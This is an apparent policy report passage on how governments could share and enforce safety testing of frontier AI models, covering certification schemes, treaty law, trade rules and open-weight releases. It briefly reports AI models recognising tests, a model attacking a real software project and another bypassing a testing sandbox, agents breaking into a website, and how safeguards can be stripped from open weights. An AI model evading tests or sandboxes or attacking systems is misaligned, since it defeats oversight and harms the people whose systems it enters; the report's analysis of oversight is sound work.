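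But Article 39 doesn't help with frontier models. Notified bodies assess only some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems and some AI in medical devices. Providers of many other high-risk systems can do their own assessments. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has no notified bodies and requires no certificate before release. Even if the US and the EU had an agreement, CAISI couldn't certify a model for Europe under Article 39. If a German company built a medical device on the Californian model, a notified body might have to assess the device, but it wouldn't be testing the model for dangerous abilities.

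The EU AI Office can still use foreign evidence. The documents it requests from the company could include a report from AISI or CAISI. The office could then consider the report's data and draw its own conclusion, without a new agreement or a change in the law.

### Certifying countries instead of models

After BCCI, host states started to judge a bank's home supervisor as well as the bank. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest proposal to do this for AI. It proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models. The organization would not cover military AI.

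Governments would first agree on minimum standards. In one version, a country would have to license three things:

- models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations, with information about the training going to the regulator before it starts and an evaluation by the company or a third party
- the companies that train large models, which would have to show that their systems are secure
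- large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

The organisation would then check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues model this check on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The FATF assesses whether a country's rules achieve 11 expected outcomes and publicly lists weak performers.

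A certificate would matter because members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Governments usually have to find the will to punish a rule-breaker, but these restrictions would apply automatically unless a government acted to avoid them.

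The organisation's staff would rarely enter developers' offices. The home country's regulator would deal with the Californian company and act as a "firewall" between the company's secrets and the international staff. The US government should find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors. But people who write standards for frontier models need to know how those models work, and Trager and colleagues admit that they have no complete solution to this problem. They suggest methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted for handling national intelligence, such as confidential briefings for its director and a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, though other members would find that less convincing.

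Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties. The organisation would also help countries pass audits. After an aviation audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The organisation's board would include countries, technical experts and civil society. It would reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for the leading nuclear countries.

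Trager and colleagues cite the record of similar bodies. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The FATF figure shows that countries will change their laws to avoid a bad rating, and this is the most important part of the plan. The aviation figure is weaker evidence because jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts also made flying safer.

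The plan assumed that the leading countries would soon license AI development. The United States hasn't done so, and the June 2026 order rules out using its testing scheme for licensing. The country that builds most of the best models would therefore fail these standards. The other members would have to turn away American AI, and few would. Trager and colleagues foresaw that the system could collapse if a few key markets left. They suggest that a small group could start first, but without the United States it would mostly certify countries that build no frontier models.

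The import rule would also be hard to apply. AI now helps write so much software that a ban on goods involving uncertified AI could cover almost any product with a chip. A rule about access to the models themselves would be simpler.

Even if the system worked, certification would show Kenya only that another country has a good regulator, not that a particular model is safe. Good regulators make mistakes. The FAA was probably the most respected aviation authority in the world in 2017, when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Countries can still make their own safety judgments in aviation. The FAA runs its own checks on foreign aviation authorities and can bar a country's airlines, and Britain stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed. A host state should want the same freedom for AI models.

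### Who would certify whom

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed something that sounds similar in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 came back. He called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse models' abilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

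Belfield proposes a third version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of testing institutes.

| Proposal | Who certifies | Who needs a certificate | What they lose without it |
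|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | An independent international body | Countries | Export markets for products that use AI, and perhaps chips |
| International AI Agency (2024) | An international agency | Countries | Advanced chips |
| Altman's forum (2026) | A US-led forum | Countries and companies | Frontier models and markets |

The 2023 plan puts most pressure on countries that sell AI, because buyers can close their markets. Germany and Japan could use it to make the United States regulate its developers properly. Altman's plan would put most of the pressure on countries that buy AI. Kenya would have to satisfy a forum led by the country where the models are built, or risk losing access to them. OpenAI would also need certification, but it could expect more favorable treatment from a forum led by its own government than from one led by its customers. Belfield's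 plan falls between the two, since the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips.

Altman's forum has better prospects than the other two because it offers the United States something. The idea had come up at the G7 summit in June, where company executives joined world leaders for lunch. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said afterwards that he hoped common standards would help to ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. This was an attractive offer a few days after the order that cut off all foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The board coordinates financial regulators but can't give them orders.

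Host states should ask for changes before they join. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the results be enforceable. Host states should also ask for seats on whatever committee withdraws certificates and for access to the test data behind each decision, because otherwise they would be accepting American conclusions labelled as international.

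Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed a US federal agency that could block the release of a model. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded US body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Either could be useful to other countries because it would issue formal, reasoned decisions that they could accept or reject.

### How much to accept now

If all ten members of the international testing network ran the same chemistry tests on a new model with its safeguards off, the developer would have to support ten teams, and all ten would have access to the model's most dangerous version. If each institute had a 1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, compared with about 2% for two institutes. The 1% is invented, and good security could make the real figure much smaller, but the risk would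 still grow with the number of testers.

Two testers are still better than one, as the joint tests showed, and one should come from outside the developer's home state. A government has reasons to go easy on its own companies, and CAISI's mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. When CAISI tests a Chinese model, it has an incentive to be harsh. Other governments should therefore take it especially seriously if CAISI reports that an American model is dangerous, or if a Chinese institute reports that a Chinese model is.

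Tests aren't yet good enough to support much more than an exchange of data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes AISI's view from 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since, but models have also become better at recognising tests. The paper also discusses researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. But a failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A host state can therefore accept a report of a working jailbreak from almost anyone, because another tester can confirm it in minutes, but it should be much slower to accept a report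 that nobody found one.

Few institutes are ready for others to rely on their test results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. If an agreement required members to accept data from every other member, they would have to accept some poor data. The two-week visits that software certifiers use would help members decide whose data to accept.

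Countries can also disagree about how much risk is tolerable even when they agree on every fact. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief on cooperation between AISI and the EU AI Office, suggests that the two bodies recognise each other's evaluation results but set their own risk thresholds to suit their priorities. The two bodies would run separate tests where sensitive information is involved, and would interpret the same results independently where methods are uncertain. This is sensible because their jobs are so different.

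For now, a host state should accept data from institutes it has reason to trust, accept narrow conclusions that it could check, and keep the decision about use in its territory. It also needs to see the records so that it can check them. Suppose CAISI sends Kenya 1,000 recorded answers with their grades, and Kenyan specialists regrade 50 of them at random. If a tenth of the grades are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If only 2% are wrong, it is about 64%. The check wouldn't show whether CAISI's questions were hard enough or its records complete. But two people could do it in a day or two without access to the model, which would leave Kenya most of its thirty days for tests that nobody else will run.

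## Whether agreements bind and how they could be enforced

If CAISI promised to send Kenya its test records and then stopped sending them, Kenya's options would depend on what the two governments had agreed. Four recent texts cover frontier model testing, one from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and three from autumn 2026. None is a treaty, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

### Four promises about testing

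The Bletchley statement comes closest to what a host state needs. Ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, took part in the session behind it, along with the EU and ten companies. Kenya attended the summit but does not appear in the statement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "will plan to" share the outcomes of their evaluations with other countries where the developer will deploy the model, if they can do so safely, securely and appropriately. The governments also recognised their growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate the models built in their countries. But a government that plans to share its results and later decides against it has not broken its commitment.

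Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany and Kenya. These leaders and ministers call on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

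The world leaders who called for global oversight of frontier AI models mostly ask others to act. Only a law can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass one. Their call sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed it at the launch (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

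President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

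The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. An auditor could therefore approve the procedures without testing the model for dangerous abilities. The companies have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. However, they agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord gives foreign governments no role.

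Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The list of signatories includes Japan, France, Canada and the UK, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, Germany, Kenya, Google, Meta or xAI. Developers commit to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A developer that already turns testers away could argue that this wording allows it to continue.

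The more useful promise in the Paris Declaration is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. Kenya could use the repository without signing any agreement.

| Text | Who took part | Promise on testing | Legal status | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement (2023) | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Governments plan to share results with countries of use | Chair's statement | Other governments could stop sharing |
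| Call for Control (2026) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Asks companies to adopt mandatory testing | Political appeal | Very little, since the leaders promise almost nothing themselves |
| White House Accord (2026) | The US president and six companies | Companies hire an outside auditor of their controls | Voluntary pledge | Bad publicity, or a new American law |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Companies support independent evaluation where appropriate | Non-binding declaration | Bad publicity, or less cooperation |

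None of the four texts includes Germany, Japan and Kenya together. Only the oldest, which dates from the previous administration, includes both the United States and a host state.

### What makes a text binding

To decide whether a document is binding, whatever its title, courts ask whether the governments meant to create legal obligations. They judge this mainly from the wording and the circumstances. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their disputed islands and sea border. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to commit his country to a legal agreement, but the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted.

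A single verb can affect whether a commitment is legally binding. In December 2015, hours before governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where earlier drafts had said "should". The Obama administration thought "shall" would create a legal obligation that needed the Senate's consent, which it had no hope of getting. The organisers changed the word back and described the change as the correction of a typing error.

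The Bletchley statement uses the phrase "will plan to", which is weaker than "should". The Paris Declaration on AI uses "commit" several times, but the Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement, and Global News describes it as non-binding. Half of its signatories are companies, which can't be parties to a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's oil concession to a British company was a contract, not a treaty, even though the League of Nations had helped bring it about.

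A company's promise can still have legal effects in its home country. A developer that signs a contract with AISI can owe it access under ordinary contract law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could bring a case against a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had, but Kenya couldn't bring that case itself.

A treaty would give Kenya a claim against the US government. Articles 26 and 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) require states to perform their treaties in good faith and bar them from using their own law as an excuse for failing to. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law. If the US government promised Kenyan testers thirty days of access to each new model and had no statute to make the Californian company comply, it would be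 in breach.

### Why a treaty still needs domestic law

Kenya could be right that a testing agreement was breached and still not get access to the AI system. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that American officials had denied 51 Mexican prisoners their treaty right to contact their consulate, and it ordered the United States to review their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the judgment bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts didn't have to enforce it, because Congress had not made it domestic law and the president couldn't do so alone. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51 prisoners, that August.

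ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts apply a treaty provision as law only if it is "self-executing" or a statute has put it into effect, and that they have been reluctant to find provisions self-executing. A clause on access to an unreleased model would almost certainly need a statute, because someone has to decide which companies it covers, what they must hand over and what happens if they refuse.

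The president has two ways to bind the United States internationally. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement doesn't need that vote (Mulligan 2018, *International Law and Agreements*). The president can base it on an earlier treaty, an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. Most American agreements now take this form because it is much quicker. But an executive agreement that rests on the president's powers alone is a weak basis for new duties on a private company, and the next president can usually end it.

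An act of Congress can compel the company. It needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, though in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could require developers to admit cleared foreign testers, fine those that refuse, and give CAISI the staff to organise the visits. The act wouldn't create an obligation to Kenya, because Congress could repeal it the following year, so a dependable arrangement needs the agreement as well as the act.

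The United States has combined a treaty with a domestic law for chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and inspections of those plants began in 2000. If an owner refuses, the government can get a warrant and impose a fine. Inspectors can't send samples to laboratories abroad. The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception that the convention doesn't contain.

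A testing act could borrow most of this. Kenyan testers would work on the company's servers, where the parameters would stay, just as chemical samples stay in the country. Host states should try to narrow the president's right to refuse, because a broad right would allow what reportedly happened to AISI in September. They could ask that any refusal come with a written reason and a time limit.

Amendments that Congress passed in 2022 require the secretary of state to send it "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as binding agreements, with a description of the legal authority for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* explains that the change took effect in September 2023 and covers instruments likely to have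 a significant impact on American foreign policy. A non-binding memorandum that let Kenya test unreleased American models would probably qualify.

Host states have smaller legal problems, since they would mostly receive access. Germany, for instance, probably couldn't sign an agreement that affected the AI Act's rules on models, because the EU has taken over that subject. The EU would have to sign instead. It can already demand access to models on its market and fine developers that refuse.

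### When a company's breach becomes a state's

Suppose the United States has promised by treaty that its developers will give Kenyan testers versions of their models without safeguards, and a Californian company secretly leaves some filters on. The testers find little harmful behavior and report that the model is fairly harmless. The company has deceived them, but it isn't obvious that the United States has broken its promise.

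Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and agencies, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for a company's conduct just because the company is in its territory. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the attack itself was not Iran's act. But the court also held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, and that the continuing occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it.

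If the White House had told the company to leave the filters on, the United States would therefore be responsible. It would also be responsible for the reported request in September to keep new models from AISI, if it had owed Britain access. Officials made that request, so it would have been an act of the United States even if the companies had ignored it.

If no official knew about the filters, whether the United States is in breach depends on what it promised. A promise that Kenyan testers "will receive" the right version is broken whenever they don't receive it. A promise to "ensure" that companies cooperate usually requires only proper care. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Law of the Sea tribunal's chamber held that a state sponsoring a mining company must have suitable laws and enforce them, but isn't liable just because the company broke the rules. It added that a contract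 with the company does not by itself meet the state's obligation. CAISI's voluntary agreements would probably be insufficient for the same reason.

Host states should ask home states to guarantee access for testing, because a home state can quickly check whether access has been given. They can't reasonably ask for a guarantee of safety, because no government can ensure that a model will do no harm.

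Governments also use AI agents themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that international law should treat these agents' actions as those of the state that deployed them, and proposes building agents that refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. This could matter when a testing institute's experiment goes wrong abroad, as AISI's did when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. But the proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it wouldn't give Kenya any more access to a private developer's model.

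### From a report to a response

An agreement could handle the case of the hidden filters in stages, starting with reporting. After each release, the United States would file a page listing which foreign testers had access, to which version and for how many days, and the testers would file their own reports. Kenyan testers might write that the model kept refusing requests that a version without safeguards should have answered.

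Governments often miss reporting deadlines. Only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris climate agreement submitted new national plans by the February 2025 deadline. A report on testing should therefore be short, and members could withhold their own test results from a government that hadn't filed one.

Someone also has to inspect the testing process. *Treaty-Following AI* describes intrusive monitoring as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, since inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the rule they are checking. This inspection could expose very little. Two inspectors with security clearances from countries outside the dispute, such as Japan and the UK, could check the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them. They would also need the company's record of which filters were running, because a filter can be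 a separate program that leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend much broader inspections, covering the models, the company's information security and its management. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose visitors read documents and interview staff to judge whether a nuclear plant's operator takes safety seriously. They also cite researchers who would let private auditors run routine benchmarks and leave the most sensitive tests to public bodies with security clearance. The auditors under the White House Accord could do some of this work, but the companies choose them. An agreement could at least require that host states' institutes see the auditors' reports.

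The home state can't be left to decide alone whether there has been a breach. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a committee of ten member countries for this. A country can report another's failure or its own. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline for ending production of CFCs, which destroy ozone. The other members restricted Russia's CFC exports, donors helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. A similar committee might find that the Californian company had made an honest mistake, and give the Kenyans ten more days with the right version.

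If the United States rejected the finding, the two governments would need a way to settle the dispute. A court is too slow, because the International Court of Justice took nearly four years to decide the case about Uruguay's pulp mills. The United States also withdrew its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. Three arbitrators with thirty days to decide would be more realistic, and they could order the company's government to let the testers back in while the case continued.

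The last stage is a response. The mildest option is for other members to stop sending the United States their test results and warnings about jailbreaks. This costs no money, but it makes everyone a little less safe, and it works only on a government that values the information. The US government would miss AISI's findings much more than Kenya's. Host states could also suspend their recognition of CAISI's data and demand their own tests. The developer would then have to support several more testing teams, so the expense would fall on the company that cheated. The harshest option is to bar the model from their markets.

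Under treaty law, a serious breach allows the injured state to suspend its own obligations. It can also take countermeasures outside the treaty, which are acts that would normally be illegal. It must first ask the other state to comply, and the countermeasures must be proportionate and aimed at getting it to do so. Under a non-binding text, a government can stop cooperating whenever it likes because it never had a legal duty to cooperate. A treaty would have given Britain a legal claim in September, but it would also prevent Britain from ending cooperation with the United States over something trivial.

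### Refusing a model under trade law

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably covers a chatbot that a company offers from servers abroad. All members must treat each other's services equally well. They must also keep their markets open in the sectors they have listed. The EU and Japan have both listed computer services, though governments haven't settled exactly where AI models fit. If Japan blocked the Californian model and couldn't justify doing so, the United States could argue that Japan had broken its commitments.

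In the closest case, the United States banned online betting services from abroad, and Antigua, which had a large betting industry, complained that the United States had committed to opening that sector. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the ban amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order, but the United States still lost because an American statute seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

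A host state could use the same exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It could also use the exception for measures necessary to protect human life and health. If the Californian company refused to let anyone test a model that was probably good at attacking hospitals, Japan would have a strong case for keeping the model out. Japan would have to apply the same rule to Japanese and Chinese models, and consider whether a milder measure, such as limiting the model to vetted users, would work equally well.

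The security exception looks broader because it covers action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But the action must fall into one of a few categories, and the only one likely to apply here is a war or other emergency in international relations. WTO panels have insisted on judging for themselves whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 a panel rejected the United States' claim that a similar exception covered its steel tariffs. A failed safety test wouldn't normally count as such an emergency.

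Market refusal is therefore easier to defend as protection than as punishment. Suppose the US government stopped filing its reports, and Japan responded by blocking an American model that Japanese testers had already found safe. Japan would be using the ban to make the United States keep a promise. Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks containing corn syrup, most of which came from the United States, as a way to make the Americans comply with the North American trade agreement. The Appellate Body rejected that defence in 2006. An agreement on testing should tie any ban to the particular model and end it once the company allows the test.

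Article VII of GATS also covers recognition. When a country authorises service suppliers, it may accept licences, certificates or requirements met in another country, but it must give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own standards deserve recognition. If Kenya accepted CAISI's tests as part of a licence for AI services, it would have to give a Chinese institute the chance to qualify, though it could still reject the institute if its work was poor. The rule is harder to apply if Kenya only uses American data to inform its own judgement, because it isn't then licensing anyone on the basis of that data.

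### Leaving an agreement

A government can usually leave a binding agreement it doesn't like. Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties, mostly on weapons and the environment, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The terms mainly set out how one member can withdraw early, with notice periods ranging from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None of the treaties specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

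States do withdraw from international agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice to leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still disagree about whether it did.

Countries might still be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal from such a treaty only if the members intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government can also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but the change must be one the members didn't foresee, and it must radically alter their remaining obligations. Hungary used this argument to try to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, citing the fall of communism and new environmental knowledge, but the International Court of Justice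 rejected it in 1997. A country that signed an agreement on frontier AI would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't foreseen improvements in the models.

Finke recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, for a different kind of agreement, one that would limit the computing power used in training. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

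If the notice period for withdrawal is shorter than the testing period, a party could cut testing short by withdrawing. Suppose host states get thirty days before a release and five months after it, so their work on one model takes about six months. If withdrawal required four months' notice, the United States could announce it on the day it notified them of a new model, and their rights would end two months early. Requiring six months' notice would close that gap, as would a clause that keeps the agreement in force for any model they had already been notified of. An act of Congress would also stay in force after the president had withdrawn, until Congress repealed it.

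### Voluntary terms against binding ones

Voluntary agreements are quicker to put in place than treaties. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September were due to have auditors by the end of the year. Formal talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the convention took effect in 1997. Voluntary agreements also attract parties that wouldn't or couldn't join a treaty, including the companies that own the models. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers therefore expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements, which might lead to stronger ones.

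The Bletchley statement supports this view up to a point. Britain and the United States were jointly testing unreleased models within a year, although the statement didn't oblige them to. But when the White House reportedly asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, Britain had nothing in the statement to enforce. Making the statement a treaty probably wouldn't have helped, because its main promise was to share test results where appropriate, and Britain needed a right to run its own tests.

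Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris Declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticises the September call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, saying that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that governments should enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking. Both men want domestic enforcement, which suits the EU because it has the law and the market to make it work, but does not suit Kenya.

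Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers who want a treaty disagree about what it should cover. Proposed thresholds for regulating models range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Some researchers prefer a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. The review recommends a treaty with a computing threshold. A network of testing institutes would oversee audits of models above it and could pause their development. The United States, which won't license releases at home, is very unlikely to give foreign institutes that power.

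The framework approach is more promising for testing. Governments agreed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 with almost no firm obligations, and added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol only two years later. It helped that few companies made those chemicals, just as few companies build frontier models today. A first agreement could bind governments to name a contact, give notice of new models and report on access. Test methods could go in an annex that the institutes update every few months, because a treaty that fixed them would soon be out of date.

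A binding agreement doesn't guarantee compliance either, especially for a small country. After Antigua won its gambling case, arbitrators allowed it in 2007 to retaliate against the United States by up to 21 million dollars a year, but the United States still didn't open its market to Antigua's betting companies. Kenya would be in much the same position if it acted alone and won a ruling on access. It would do better in an agreement with the EU and Japan if all the parties had promised to respond to violations together.

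The next opportunity for an agreement may be the UK's G20 presidency. Stanciuc reports that Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The United States and China are both G20 members, and neither signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, so anything they both accept will probably be voluntary. The UK could still ask for a promise that is easy to check, such as publishing after every release how many days foreign testers had with the model.

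## Open-weight models and countries outside an agreement

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could still repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once other people had copies, neither Moonshot nor any government could get them back.

### After the weights are public

Anthropic could respond to the Amazon jailbreak by adding a new filter for every Fable 5 user, because they were all using the model on Anthropic's servers. The developer of an open-weight model with the same weakness could only publish a better version, and an attacker would keep the old one. The attacker might not need a jailbreak at all. Filters are usually separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out, and a little extra training can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

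A model's size limits who can do this. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory even when heavily compressed, so running it requires an expensive server. Most teenagers couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang could rent a server.

Penalties are weaker too. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the developer could only take the files off its own site, and a Chinese company that gives its model away may have no European customers or bank account from which to collect a fine. Governments can still act against businesses that distribute the model. Z.AI offers its GLM models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A government could order Amazon to stop, which would keep the model from banks and hospitals, but probably not from the gang. *Beyond Training*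 rates twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and finds that fifteen already have some basis in technology that commercial providers run. The ratings don't cover people who run a model on their own machines.

Governments may not know who uses these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

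A schedule of testing thirty days before release and five months after it can therefore work only for a hosted model. With an open-weight model, any test that might change the release decision has to come before the weights are out. Testers also need to examine the model without filters and after retraining to make it more dangerous, because strangers will soon have both versions. A staged release like Kimi K3's would give testers time if the first stage lasted two or three months instead of eleven days, and if the developer let them retrain the model during that stage.

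Open weights also help a country like Kenya, because its testers can inspect and retrain the model without asking Moonshot or Beijing. That is better access than AISI usually gets to American models. Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. It says Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Banning open weights altogether would remove these benefits. A longer wait before releasing the weights of the few models with unusually dangerous abilities would sacrifice far less.

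### How the United States tests Chinese models

No government needs permission to test a model that the public can already use. CAISI began such testing in 2025 with models from DeepSeek, which it found lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. A later evaluation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also found V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

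The newest published evaluation is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested only the model's hacking capabilities. They ran the tests before its weights were released and published the results on 23 July, four days before the planned release date.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

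The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Later steps are harder, as TechInformed points out, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

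One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, since the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and nobody can revoke the access of someone who has the weights. But the simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company's network would be harder to attack.

Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Testers also couldn't examine the effects of retraining until the weights were released, and by then everyone else could get them too. The Tribune reports that researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at AISI, which would have been useful to know in July.

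CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 came out about three weeks after the weights and was broader. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, so a good score on jailbreaks shows little about what a determined attacker could do.

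### When a rival does the testing

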